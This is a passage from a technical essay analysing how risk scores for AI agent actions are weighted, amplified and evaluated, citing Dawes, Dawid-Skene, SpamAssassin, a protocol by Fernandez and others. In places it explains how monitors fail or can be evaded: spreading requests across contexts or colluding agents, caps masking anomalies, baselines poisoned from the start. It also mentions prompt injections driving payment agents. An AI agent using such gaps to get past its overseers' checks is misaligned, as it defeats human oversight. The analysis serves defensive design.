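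Both procedures record who judged what, which neither AEGIS nor Palo Alto Networks does. They also make trade-offs visible, so experts can say whether they accept them. In Palo Alto Networks' score, for example, the worst result on irreversibility counts the same as results of 0.6 on both data sensitivity and instruction mismatch. If experts would accept no trade-off for a permanent deletion, they need a hard rule rather than a larger weight.

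But a check's weight has to reflect both how bad the outcome would be and how well the check's result predicts that outcome. If the mismatch check gives a high result for half of all harmless actions, it deserves little weight, however much everyone cares about following instructions. Experts are a reasonable source for how bad an outcome would be, but even careful questioning can't reveal how well a check predicts it when nobody has compared the check's results with what actually happened.

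### The case for equal weights

If nobody knows the right weights, it may be best to weight all the predictors equally. Psychologists found decades ago that adding up the predictors often works about as well as more elaborate methods.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collects studies in which people predicted a diagnosis, students' grades or later ratings by faculty from several numerical measures, and compares their predictions with those of formulas using the same measures. The first formula takes its weights from a statistical model of each person's predictions. The second uses random weights with the correct signs, the third uses equal weights, and the fourth uses weights fitted to part of the data and tested on the rest. The numbers below are correlations between the predictions and the true outcome.

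| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

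Equal weights did better than the judges and the models of the judges in every study. Fitted weights did better than equal weights only in the diagnosis study, which had 861 patients. The other studies had about 100 students each, and Dawes says that fitted weights need about 15 to 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal weights. He says the judges did poorly because people know what to look for but are bad at combining the information.

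Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, considers k unrelated predictors that have the same spread and whose ideal weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. He calculates that giving every predictor a weight of 0.5 loses less than k/96 of the variance in the outcome. The correct figure under his assumptions is k/48, because his calculation leaves out the density of the distribution, but that is still only about 6 percent for three predictors. His assumptions cannot hold for four unrelated checks, which would on average explain more than 100 percent of the variance in harm.

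Wainer advises pointing every predictor in the right direction, putting them all on a standard scale, and adding them up. A check whose direction is unclear therefore has to be dropped. Command length might be one such check, since a long command could be a convoluted attack or just a carefully written one. Dawes calls equal weighting without standardisation "nonsensical".

Some of this carries over to agent actions, especially the warning not to read much into the difference between weights of 0.25 and 0.30. But the studies ranked people on fairly common outcomes. When critics objected that correlations ignore the fact that some mistakes are worse than others, Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative, such as picking the best applicants. An action score, by contrast, is used to judge one action at a time against a threshold, and only the top of the ranking matters.

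Two scores can agree well overall and still disagree about which actions rank highest. Dawes notes that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are unrelated. If X and Y are normally distributed and each score flags its top 2.8 percent of actions, as in the earlier example, each flags fewer than half of the actions the other flags.

### How much a check really counts

Standard scales matter because, as with the skill ratings of Hossain and colleagues, a check's influence depends on its spread as well as its weight. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, study this in published league tables. They trace the term "effective weight" to psychologists working in 1968, who defined it as

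effective weight of check i = Cov(wᵢ × rᵢ, score) / Var(score)

where wᵢ is the stated weight and rᵢ is the check's result. The effective weights of all the checks add up to 1. If the checks vary independently, each one's share is proportional to its squared weight times its variance, wᵢ² × σᵢ², where σᵢ is its standard deviation, or spread. A check with a weight of 0.1 and a spread of 0.40 then contributes 0.04² = 0.0016 to the variance of the score. A check with a weight of 0.4 and a spread of 0.05 contributes 0.02² = 0.0004. The check with a quarter of the weight has four times the influence.

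Suppose the invented company measures how much each of its checks varies over a month of logged actions, which requires no labels. Most actions are easy to undo and match their instructions, so those two checks hardly vary.

| Check | Weight | Spread | Weight × spread | Share of variance, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 8% |
| Data sensitivity | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 33% |
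| Instruction mismatch | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 5% |
| Outside destination | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 54% |

On an ordinary day, this is mainly a score for whether something leaves the company.

Correlation also changes a check's influence. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates staff by the plain average of three standardised measures: publications, teaching and administration. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, each of them explains about 66 percent of the variance in the total, and publications only 23 percent. (These shares overlap, so they can add up to more than 100 percent.)

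The 2008 *Times Higher Education* university ranking had a similar mismatch between weights and influence. The ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 0.20 and recruiters' opinions had 0.10, but holding the ratio constant would have removed about 20 percent of the variance in the final score, against 54 percent for recruiters' opinions. Paruolo and colleagues call this measure the main effect. They prefer it to effective weights, which can be negative and capture only straight-line relationships. They also find that changing the weights often can't correct the mismatch. With some patterns of correlation, the intended influence would require a negative weight on one of the components.

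A low share of variance isn't always a fault in a safeguard. Irreversibility varies little because permanent actions are rare, but it can still add 0.30 to the score when one occurs. The calculation shows which check determines the ranking of ordinary actions, and therefore where most false alarms are likely to come from.

Standardising the company's checks and weighting them equally amounts to dividing each by its spread. The weights, rescaled to add up to 1, become 0.38 for irreversibility, 0.15 for data sensitivity, 0.38 for instruction mismatch and 0.09 for outside destination. The deletion of the production table (Action B) now scores 0.43 and goes to review, while the routine export (Action A) drops to 0.22 and the public web page (Action C) to 0.13.

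The success of equal weights here depends on which month the company happened to measure. Suppose the agent spends the next month deleting temporary files, and the spread of irreversibility rises to 0.30. Its recalculated weight would be only 0.17, and the table deletion would score 0.24 and go through. Paruolo and colleagues warn that standardisation may work badly for very skewed measures, and a check for rare dangers is highly skewed. At the least, the spreads should come from a fixed reference period, so that the agent's routine actions can't lower the check's weight.

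### Inferring accuracy from agreement

The spread of a check's scores shows how much the check affects the composite score, but not how much it should. One family of methods tries to estimate each check's accuracy without labels. These methods assume that accurate checks tend to agree because they respond to the same underlying risk, while inaccurate ones give scattered results.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out the classic version for patient records, where several observers record an answer and nobody knows the true one. For checks that each say "harmful" or "harmless", it goes like this:

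1. Start with a provisional label for every action, usually the majority verdict of the checks.
2. Treat those labels as true, and estimate the base rate and how often each check is right on harmful and on harmless actions.
3. Use these estimates to work out afresh how likely each action is to be harmful, giving more influence to the checks that seem accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

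The result is a weighted vote. If a check catches a share ψ of harmful actions and clears a share η of harmless ones, its weight is

log [ψη / ((1 − ψ)(1 − η))]

A check that catches 80 percent of harmful actions and clears 95 percent of harmless ones gets a weight of 4.3, while one that catches 60 percent and clears 80 percent gets 1.8. The procedure can settle on poor weights if the first guess is bad.

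Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, found a more direct route. Write each verdict as +1 or −1, and let π be a check's balanced accuracy, the average of ψ and η. If the checks make independent errors, the covariance between checks i and j is

qᵢⱼ = (2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1) × 4p(1 − p)

where p is the base rate. All the covariances can be measured without labels. With three checks, q₁₂ divided by q₂₃ equals (2π₁ − 1) divided by (2π₃ − 1), so the data show how far check 1 is above chance compared with check 3. In simulations with 100 independent classifiers and 600 cases, half of them positive, the method put the best classifier first at least 80 percent of the time.

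Agent actions are a much harder case, partly because harm is rare. The factor 4p(1 − p) is 1 when half of all actions are harmful, but about 0.04 when 1 percent are. If each check catches 80 percent of harmful actions and clears 95 percent of harmless ones, the covariance between two checks is 0.022 at a base rate of 1 percent. The sampling error over 10,000 actions is about 0.003, which is tolerable. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, the covariance is 0.0022, barely larger than the sampling error of 0.0021.

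More data would solve that problem, but if checks share errors, it only makes a wrong estimate more precise. Suppose two of three such checks read the same misleading description and raise the same false alarms, while the third works independently. At a base rate of 1 percent, the covariance between the first two rises from 0.022 to 0.21. The formula then makes each of them look more than nine times as far above chance as the third, although all three are equally accurate.

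Parisi and colleagues ran 33 machine-learning methods on 17 datasets. On some datasets, including one from the music site Last.fm, many of the methods made identical mistakes, which violated the independence assumption. Even there, their approach gave Dawid and Skene's procedure a starting point at least as good as majority voting did. They also show that the approach can withstand a group of classifiers that collude, provided the group is small enough. That offers little protection to a safeguard with four checks, because two colluding checks would already be half of the total. In several of the agent systems described earlier, one language model supplies all the ratings after reading the same material, so independent errors would be surprising.

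Another difficulty is that the method finds whatever hidden property makes the checks agree, which may not be harm. If four checks all tend to fire on long shell commands, the method will estimate how well each of them detects long shell commands. Agreement among the checks can't reveal that mistake, but even a small labelled sample would.

### What fitting the weights requires

The open-source mail filter SpamAssassin works much like a composite risk score. Many small rules each add points to a message, and a high enough total marks it as spam. However, SpamAssassin's points are set using messages already labelled as spam or legitimate.

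SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes the collection used for version 3.1.0, about a million real messages that some 15 volunteers had sorted by hand. Each volunteer ran all the rules over their own mail and submitted a log of which rules fired. A program then searched for the points that would classify the most messages correctly. SpamAssassin first used a genetic algorithm for this search and later switched to a simple neural network, which was much faster. SpamAssassin's *Running the Perceptron to generate scores* explains that, before producing the final points, the developers compared settings by ten-fold cross-validation, which means fitting on nine tenths of the data, testing on the rest, and rotating through all ten parts.

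The project fits four sets of points, one for each combination of installations with or without network tests and with or without a Bayesian filter. A rule's best weight depends on which other rules are running. Fitting accounts for this automatically, but someone who sets weights by hand has to guess how the other rules affect each weight.

Labelling the mail takes much of the work. Volunteers may use the filter to pre-sort their mail, but the SpamAssassin project requires them to verify every verdict by hand, since otherwise the new points would reproduce the old mistakes. The legitimate mail has to include messages that look like spam, such as business discussions of sales and mortgages. Fitted weights go out of date as spammers change their tricks, so the project also advises against using spam more than six months old.

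Agent developers can copy the procedure more easily than they can get the data for it. Spam is plentiful, and people can usually recognise it in their own inbox at a glance. Harmful agent actions are rarer, and judging one may require finding out what the user wanted and what the command would have done. Labels taken from the safeguard's own decisions would have the flaw that SpamAssassin's rule is meant to prevent. Tannenbaum's feedback loop partly avoids this by using later human decisions, but a harmful action that the system allowed can lead to a corrected score only if somebody notices it.

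### Testing how much the weights matter

Even if no method can establish the right weights, a team can find out which decisions depend on them. It can do this without labels by changing the weights, rescoring the same actions and counting the decisions that change.

To test the weights, we can raise or lower each one by 0.10 in turn and adjust the other three in proportion so that the total stays at 1. Applying the eight resulting sets of weights to the three invented actions, plus the export when it looks unusual, gives 32 decisions, of which three change. The table deletion goes to review if irreversibility gets more weight. The unusual export goes through if instruction mismatch gets more weight or outside destination gets less. These decisions change close to the stated weights. For example, raising the weight on irreversibility from 0.30 to 0.35, after rounding, is enough to send the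 deletion to review.

A wider test treats every possible set of weights as equally likely, as long as none is negative and they add up to 1.

| Action | Decision with the stated weights | Share of all possible weightings that flag it |
|---|---|---|
| A: routine export | allow | 8% |
| A, when unusual | review | 66% |
| B: table deletion | allow | 27% |
| C: public web page | allow | 24% |

Nearly three quarters of all weightings let the deletion through, and across all weightings it is flagged barely more often than the harmless web page. The problem is therefore more that the score adds the checks together than which weights it uses. Whether the unusual export is flagged does depend on the weights, so the company should be able to defend the ones it chose.

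With real logs, a team would draw sets of weights from the range its experts consider plausible and score every logged action with each set. It should compare the number of changed decisions with the number of flags, not with the number of actions. In the earlier example, the system flagged 278 of 10,000 actions. If new weights changed 100 decisions, 99 percent of decisions would stay the same, but the changes would equal more than a third of the flags.

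In a test of this kind in the British guidance, raising one weight from 50 to 60 percent and lowering two others swaps the top two options, which then score 83 and 82.5 points. The guidance treats the swap as a reason for the group to discuss again which trade-offs matter most, not as proof that the new weights are better.

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) insists on settling weights before anyone looks at the test results. The paper deals with software that reads invoices and bank statements, where weights are also decisions about risk. The same restraint makes sense for action scores, since anyone who sees the results will be tempted to keep whichever weights flag the deletion. A team that changes its weights after a sensitivity test would therefore need new actions to test them on.

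## Raising the score when behaviour is unusual

The invented company has no better justification for its multiplier of 1.5 than for its weights. The multiplier applies to fewer actions, but it can change the outcome for any that score near a threshold, as it did for the export at three in the morning. Whether this helps depends on what the company counts as unusual and how often unusual actions are harmful.

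### Ways to measure unusualness

The simplest measures apply the same rule to every agent. The protocol Fernandez describes adds 15 points to a request made outside business hours. Ascend's *Risk Score Calculation*, part of the documentation for a commercial product that scores agents' actions, lists multipliers of 1.3 for after-hours actions and 1.2 for weekend actions. These rules don't require a history of the agent's behaviour, but they treat a nightly backup agent as unusual every time it runs.

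Other measures count recent events. The second version of Fernandez's scoring rules adds

- 20 points if the agent has made more than 10 requests in the last 60 seconds
- 15 points if it has made the same kind of request on the same resource at least three times in five minutes
- 15 points if it has had at least three denials in 24 hours

Together these can add 50 points, although Fernandez's table of factors gives a maximum of 30. The limits are the same for every agent unless someone adjusts them. Fernandez suggests matching the repetition limit to the bursts that legitimate agents produce, since an agent that regularly polls a server would otherwise keep triggering it.

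A baseline lets a monitor compare an agent's behaviour with what is normal for that agent. *KYA* describes a monitor that tracks an agent's warning signals per minute and alerts an operator when the rate is well above the previous hour's. The same approach works for any quantity. If an agent normally sends 40 emails a day with a standard deviation of 10, then 90 emails in a day is five standard deviations above normal.

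A "new tool" can be one outside the agent's approved list or one the agent has never used. *KYA* counts calls to tools outside the approved list and treats them as the strongest single sign of misbehaviour. This check compares the call with a configuration, so it is close to a hard rule. Checking for tools the agent has never used means comparing the call with the agent's history, so the first use of every approved tool will look unusual.

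### How a multiplier changes decisions

Suppose the system multiplies a score s by m whenever an action is unusual, and the decision changes at a threshold t. An action that already scores t or more gets flagged anyway. An action below t gets flagged only if m × s ≥ t, so the multiplier changes the outcome only when

t/m ≤ s < t

With m = 1.5 and t = 0.40, this band runs from 0.267 to 0.40. The multiplier therefore has the same effect as lowering the company's thresholds for unusual actions, from 0.40 to 0.267 for review and from 0.70 to 0.467 for blocking.

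The smallest multiplier that would flag an action is t/s. This is 1.14 for the table deletion (Action B, score 0.35), 1.40 for the export (Action A, 0.285) and 1.74 for the public web page (Action C, 0.23). If all three looked unusual, a multiplier of 2 would send the export and the web page to review and block the deletion, whose score would reach 0.70.

The number of false alarms that amplification adds is the number of harmless actions in the band times the share of them that are unusual. If 12 percent of 10,000 harmless actions score between 0.267 and 0.40, and 5 percent of those are unusual, reviewers get 60 more harmless actions, which adds 0.6 percentage points to the false positive rate. The running example had a false positive rate of 2 percent, so amplification could account for nearly a third of it.

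The benefit depends on how many harmful actions score in the same band. Suppose there are also 100 harmful actions, of which 15 score in the band and 40 percent of those are unusual. The multiplier catches six more harmful actions, with ten false alarms for each one. It doesn't help catch a harmful action that scores 0.10, however unusual, because it raises the score only to 0.15, which is still far below the threshold.

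### Adding a penalty or reducing trust

Adding a penalty a changes the outcome for scores from t − a up to t. With a penalty of 0.15, the band for review runs from 0.25 to 0.40, nearly the same as with the multiplier. The two methods differ more at the threshold for blocking, because a multiplier raises high scores by more than low ones, while a penalty raises all scores equally. The multiplier raises an unusual action's score from 0.50 to 0.75, and the system blocks the action. The penalty raises the same score to 0.65, and the action goes to review.

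*KYA* adds a penalty to the score of a whole agent, based on what the agent has done wrong in the last 24 hours:

penalty = min(50, Σ w × log₂(1 + c))

Here c is how often one kind of misbehaviour occurred and w is its weight. The logarithm keeps a single repeated signal from dominating. *KYA* states that one out-of-scope tool call plus one leak of personal data counts as more suspicious than ten out-of-scope calls. With equal weights, the formula gives the opposite result, scoring the first case 2 and the second 3.46. The statement holds only if a leak has at least about 2.5 times the weight of an out-of-scope call.

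Instead of changing one action's score, a system can reduce its trust in the agent, which affects every later action. Biao (2025), in *SecureBank*, proposes this for access to banking systems, not for AI agents:

trust after = trust before × e^(−λA)

A is how anomalous the event was, and λ sets how quickly trust falls. If λA is 0.69, each anomaly halves the trust, so two of them reduce a trust of 0.8 to 0.2. The formula doesn't cover how trust recovers. It also fails for negative values, which are possible because Biao's trust score subtracts financial risk. Halving a trust of −0.4 gives −0.2, so an anomaly would raise the scores of the least trusted requests. Biao presents the equation as part of a design and doesn't claim to have validated it.

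*KYA* instead subtracts fixed amounts from a trust score. Agents, human users and automated services all start at 50 out of 100. They lose 15 points for trying to reach another customer's data, 10 for a data leak, 3 for an out-of-scope tool call and 2 for an action that the policy gate blocks. Lost trust gradually returns.

### What the multiplier should be

If scores were calibrated probabilities, Bayes' rule would give the right adjustment. It works on odds, meaning the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

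odds of harm, given that the action is unusual = odds before × L

L is the likelihood ratio, the share of harmful actions that are unusual divided by the share of harmless actions that are unusual. If 40 percent of harmful actions and 5 percent of harmless ones are unusual, L is 8. Multiplying an unusual action's odds of harm by 8 raises a 1 percent chance of harm to 7.5 percent and a 35 percent chance to 81 percent. The result is always a valid probability, so the rule needs no cap, whereas multiplying the 35 percent probability directly by 8 would give 280 percent.

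Bayes' rule also lowers the estimate when an action is ordinary, which the usual designs don't do. In this example, 60 percent of harmful actions and 95 percent of harmless ones are ordinary, so the odds of harm for an ordinary action should be multiplied by 0.63. This reduces a 1 percent chance of harm to about 0.6 percent. The company's multiplier leaves the scores of ordinary actions unchanged.

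Multiplying the odds by L adds log L to the log odds. So if a score behaves like log odds, as the weighted votes of Dawid and Skene do, unusual behaviour should add the same penalty to the score, whatever the action. Multiplying such a score would have no clear meaning.

L is hard to estimate. Ordinary logs give a good approximation of the share of harmless actions that are unusual, because nearly all logged actions are harmless. Estimating the share of harmful actions that are unusual requires labelled harmful actions. If a team has 20 of these and 8 were unusual, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share runs from about 19 to 64 percent, so L could be anywhere from 3.8 to 12.8 even if exactly 5 percent of harmless actions are unusual.

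L also has to be measured among actions that got the same results on the other checks. Suppose the anomaly check fires mainly when an agent sends something to a new outside address. The outside destination check has already raised the score for that, so knowing the action is unusual may add little. Using an L of 8 measured across all actions would then count much of the same evidence twice.

### Multipliers that stack

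When several multipliers are combined, the resulting factor can quickly become larger than anyone intended. *KYA* limits this in its score for whole agents by capping the combined multiplier at 2.0 and the final score at 100. The software also refuses to register a factor below 1. These multipliers all depend on how the agent is set up, not on whether its behaviour is unusual. For example, an agent that can execute code and takes input from users gets a factor of 1.5.

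*KYA* scores six example agents with and without the multipliers.

| Agent | Score before | Multiplier | Score after | Change of level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, can write in production | 86 | 1.30 | 100 | none (critical) |
| Executes code, takes user input | 63 | 1.50 | 94 | high to critical |
| Self-hosted model, personal data | 64 | 1.20 | 77 | none (high) |
| Delegates to untrusted agents | 57 | 1.20 | 68 | medium to high |
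| Highly autonomous | 100 | 1.95 | 100 | none (critical) |
| Harmless, read-only | 34 | 1.00 | 34 | none (medium) |

The band formula explains all six. The high level starts at 60 and the critical level at 85. With a multiplier of 1.2, only scores from 50 to 60 can move up to high, and 57 is in that range. Moving up to critical with the same multiplier takes a score of at least 70.8, and the self-hosted agent has 64. The comparison shows that the multipliers matter for agents in the middle of the scale. But only one of the six agents is harmless, so the comparison can't show how often the multipliers raise an agent's level by mistake.

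*MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) scores types of threat to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The base score runs from 0 to 1, and the final score, after any multiplier, runs from 0 to 10. The paper lists multipliers of 1.20 for attacks on the model's reasoning, 1.15 for attacks that chain several tools, and 1.10 for attacks that are hard to observe. These multipliers depend on the type of threat, not on whether anyone's behaviour is unusual.

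The published formula has a single multiplier, P, so the result for a threat with all three properties depends on how P combines their factors. Multiplying the factors gives 1.52, which raises a threat with a base score of 0.60 from 6.0 (medium) to 9.1 (critical). Adding the increases of 20, 15 and 10 percent gives 1.45 and a score of 8.7 (high). The worked example, direct prompt injection, doesn't show which method is intended because it applies only one factor. Its base score of 0.855 would give 8.55 without a multiplier, and the 1.20 factor alone raises that to the maximum of 10, so further factors would have made no difference.

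Ascend does score individual actions, and its pages describe the stacking differently. Ascend's *Risk Scoring Overview* lists factors of 1.5 for production, 1.4 for an administrator, 2.0 for external access, 1.3 for after hours and 1.6 for bulk operations. Ascend multiplies the weighted score by a context multiplier and caps only the final result, at 100. If all five factors apply and are multiplied together, the multiplier is about 8.7, and an action with a weighted score of 12 reaches 100.

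The code on the calculation page does multiply the factors, but it leaves out the one for bulk operations and caps the product at 2.5. The same action then scores 30, which is the default limit for automatic approval. Only actions that score at least 40 before amplification can reach 100. A security team that tuned its thresholds from the overview could expect much higher scores than the code produces.

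The cap keeps scores from growing too large, but it can also hide unusual behaviour. Production and outside access together already give 3.0, which is over the cap, so an action with both scores the same at noon on a Tuesday as at three in the morning on a Sunday. The time affects the score only when the other factors are low enough to stay under the cap.

Ascend's worked example is an analyst's update to a production table of customer data during business hours. It scores 44.5 before the production multiplier and 67 after it, enough to require a manager's approval. If the analyst ran the update in the evening, the same arithmetic would give 87, and the update would need approval from someone more senior. However, the example's category scores don't match the published code, which gives 30.5 before the multiplier and 46 after it, too low to require any approval.

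Multiplying factors also treats them as independent evidence. Under Bayes' rule, likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the signs occur independently among harmful actions and among harmless ones. Context factors often occur together for innocent reasons. A nightly job that runs from an outside cloud server gets 1.3 for being a service account, 2.0 for outside access and 1.3 for the hour, although all three follow from the decision to schedule the job there.

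### What the system counts, and for whom

Counting past requests can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. In Fernandez's Experiment 6, one agent makes 500 transfers involving a public resource, each worth 35 points. A version of the protocol without memory approves all 500, because review starts at 40. The full version approves only the first two. Its repetition rule raises the third transfer's score to 50, so the protocol sends it to review. Its frequency rule raises the eleventh's to 70, so the protocol denies it. After three denials, the protocol locks the agent out and rejects the remaining 487.

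This works well if the 500 transfers are an attack, but if they are a payroll run, the same rules stop the payroll after two payments. The experiment shows that the rules respond to repetition, but it only assumes that the repetition is harmful.

Experiment 7 shows that a counter covering too many kinds of request can raise the score of an unrelated one. An agent reads public data 11 times, and each read scores 0. It then requests a transfer involving a sensitive account. On a clean record, this request scores 50 and goes to a supervisor. After the reads, it scores 70 and the protocol denies it, because the frequency rule counts all of the agent's requests together.

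Fernandez fixes this in the next version by counting requests separately for each combination of agent, type of operation and resource. In Experiment 8, the transfer after the 11 reads scores 50 again. Eleven requests for the same operation on the same resource still reach 85 and get denied.

A narrower counter is easier to avoid, though. Suppose an agent makes many transfers in quick succession, each involving a different public resource. Under the old rule, every transfer after the first 11 in a minute would go to review. Under the new one, each transfer starts a fresh count and scores 35, so all of them go through. Fernandez acknowledges that the new version sets no overall limit on requests spread across different contexts, but argues that repetition within any one context still leads to review.

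Attackers can also spread requests across agents. In Experiment 13, which uses stricter limits, each agent gets two transfers approved before its third goes to review, so five agents working together get ten approved. Counting per resource instead of per agent would catch this, but Fernandez warns that it could penalise legitimate agents that share a busy resource.

### Unusual does not mean harmful

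Network security has a longer history with this problem. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) examine why organisations rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions, despite extensive academic research. They argue that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks at which machine learning succeeds.

An anomaly detector learns only from examples of normal activity and flags everything else as suspect, whereas a spam filter learns from examples of both spam and legitimate mail. The detector's approach works only if its examples cover everything normal, but real networks constantly produce harmless activity that nobody has seen before. When the detector correctly flags a connection as unusual, an analyst still has to find out whether it is an attack.

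For agents too, how unusual an action is can be a poor guide to whether it is harmful. A coding agent that gets a new project will use new tools, touch new files and contact new servers, and changing its model can alter all of its habits at once. A harmful action can also look ordinary. If text on a web page leads a payment agent to pay an attacker, the agent may use its usual tool at its usual time to send a typical amount.

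How strongly unusual behaviour suggests harm depends on the agent's job. Suppose that 40 percent of harmful actions are unusual in each of two deployments. In the first, an agent processes invoices and only 1 percent of its harmless actions are unusual, so the likelihood ratio is 40 and unusualness is strong evidence of harm. In the second, a coding agent does something new in 30 percent of its harmless actions, so the ratio is about 1.3 and unusualness is very weak evidence. A multiplier of 1.5 for both would be too low for the invoice agent and could be too high for the coding agent.

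Stanford lecture slides that cite Sommer and Paxson recommend narrowing a detector's scope, preferring classification to outlier detection, and aggregating measurements over suitable intervals. For an agent, a narrower check might look for the first message to a new address soon after the agent reads an outside web page. Such messages are usually harmless, but an attack could happen this way.

### New agents

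An agent with no history has no baseline, so nearly everything it does is new. If the invented company counted the first use of each tool as unusual, an agent with 20 approved tools would trigger the multiplier 20 times by using each tool once.

Fernandez's protocol appears to add a small fixed amount to the score when an agent has no history. In Experiment 5, an agent marked as having no history scores 55 for a transfer involving a sensitive account, while an agent with a clean record scores 50 in Experiment 7. Both requests go to review, so the five points don't affect the outcome here. They would affect it for a new agent whose requests would otherwise score between 35 and 39.

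Another option is to wait before applying a penalty. *KYA* can penalise an agent for delegating work to low-trust agents, but only after it has observed enough of their behaviour. This avoids penalising agents for being new, but it also gives a malicious agent a period without penalties.

Waiting doesn't guarantee a good baseline either. If an attacker controls the agent from its first day, the baseline will include the attack, and the system may later treat the agent's return to normal work as the anomaly. A team could use a baseline from older agents that do the same job, provided their work really is similar.

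### When denials lead to more denials

A system that counts its own denials as a sign of unusual behaviour can keep treating an agent as suspicious long after the original cause has gone. Fernandez's Experiment 12 follows one agent with four tools through three phases.

The agent starts with ten legitimate requests. Four weather queries score 0 and three user profile lookups score 15, so they go ahead. Two system audits score 60 and go to a supervisor, and the protocol denies one transfer of funds, which scores 80. A minute later, an injected instruction makes the agent request five more transfers and three audits. Two more denials bring the total to three, which locks the agent out, and the protocol rejects the remaining six requests regardless of type.

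An hour later, the lock has expired and the agent repeats its original ten requests. Each request's score now includes the 15 points for three denials in 24 hours.

| Tool | Before the attack | An hour after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weather query | 0, allow | 15, allow |
| User profile | 15, allow | 30, allow |
| System audit | 60, review | 75, deny |
| Transfer of funds | 80, deny | 95, deny |

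The system flags the same three requests out of ten in both phases, so the flag rate stays at 30 percent. But a supervisor could have approved the audits before the attack and no longer can.

Fernandez defends this as intentional. The audit tool has administrative powers and needs human review even when the agent is behaving normally, so he thinks denying it after a confirmed attack is reasonable. He doesn't count it as a false denial, and notes that the two low-risk tools still work. His argument has some merit, since an agent that followed a malicious instruction an hour ago may do so again.

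However, three denials trigger the lock whether or not an attack has been confirmed, so three mistaken denials would have the same effect. In this case, one of the three came from the legitimate requests in the first phase, although the attack included enough transfers to trigger the lock without it. An operator may also be especially likely to want to run an audit shortly after an attack.

The reassuring result for low-risk tools also depends on the experiment's setup. The protocol's history term can add another 20 points for a recent denial, but the reported scores include only the 15 points from the anomaly term. With both, a user profile lookup would score 50 and go to review.

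The penalty can also renew itself, because the agent's legitimate requests in the last phase produce three new denials, enough to extend it for another 24 hours. An agent that does these same ten tasks twice a day and is never attacked gets two denials a day, so it never reaches three. After a single attack, it gets three denials in every run, so under these rules the penalty would never expire.

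*KYA* avoids this loop because its gates report misbehaviour to the part of the system that tracks trust, but don't use that record to evaluate the next action. An agent's past mistakes can therefore raise its overall score and alert an operator without blocking legitimate work. But an agent that has just tried fifty forbidden things also faces the same checks as any other, at least until a person steps in. A compromise would be to let denials raise later scores only after someone has confirmed they were correct, which would require people to review denials as well as the actions waiting for approval.

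## What the base rate does to flagged actions

Reviewers need to know what share of flags are correct. This share depends on the safeguard's error rates and, when harmful actions are rare, just as much on how rare they are.

### From error rates to precision

Let p be the base rate, f the false positive rate and m the miss rate. Harmful actions that the system flags make up a share p(1 − m) of all actions, and harmless actions that it flags make up a share (1 − p)f. Precision is the harmful part of everything flagged:

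precision = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

Suppose the false positive rate is 0.4 percent and the miss rate is 17 percent. gu-log (2026) gives these figures for auto mode's classifier in a summary of Anthropic's post on auto mode. The table shows what happens to 100,000 actions at three base rates.

| Base rate | Harmful actions | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
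| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because almost all the actions are harmless in every row. Only the number of harmful actions available to catch changes. (It is a coincidence that the precision in the middle row equals the miss rate.)

The same relationship is simpler in odds:

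odds that a flag is right = p/(1 − p) × (1 − m)/f

The last factor is a likelihood ratio, like the L that measured how strongly unusual behaviour suggests harm. Here it is about 208, so a flag is very strong evidence of harm. But if only 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, multiplying the odds of harm by 208 still leaves a 98 percent chance that a flagged action is harmless. For half of the flags to be right at these error rates, about 1 action in 210 would have to be harmful.

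Reducing false positives raises precision much more than reducing misses does. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, catching every harmful action would raise precision from 17 to 20 percent, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 29 percent.

Precision measured on a test set can therefore be badly misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests a detector of failed agent runs (whole tasks, not single actions). In the test data, 87 percent of the runs had failed, and precision was between 0.97 and 0.99. At a setting that catches 63 percent of failures and flags 10 percent of successful runs, the paper's calculated precision is 25 percent if 5 percent of runs fail, and 6 percent if 1 percent do. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that watch language models, avoids the problem by using the formula above to compute precision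 at a stated base rate.

The false positive rate also depends on what harmless work the agent is doing. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that check an agent's whole run for signs of an attack. With attacks in 2 percent of runs, one detector had a precision of 11.7 percent when all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9 percent when they were all "hard negatives", the harmless runs hardest to tell from attacks. A team that measures false positives on routine file edits could get three times as many or more when the same agent starts doing deployments.

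### What a flag rate can reveal

A team with no labelled actions doesn't know its false positive or miss rate, but it can always count its flags. Write F for the flag rate. The flagged actions can't include more harmful ones than exist, so

precision ≤ p / F

If 0.1 percent of actions are harmful and a system flags 5 percent, then out of 100,000 actions it flags 5,000, of which at most 100 are harmful. Its precision is therefore at most 2 percent, and it reaches that only if it catches every harmful action. Better checks or weights can't raise precision above 2 percent unless they also make the system flag fewer actions.

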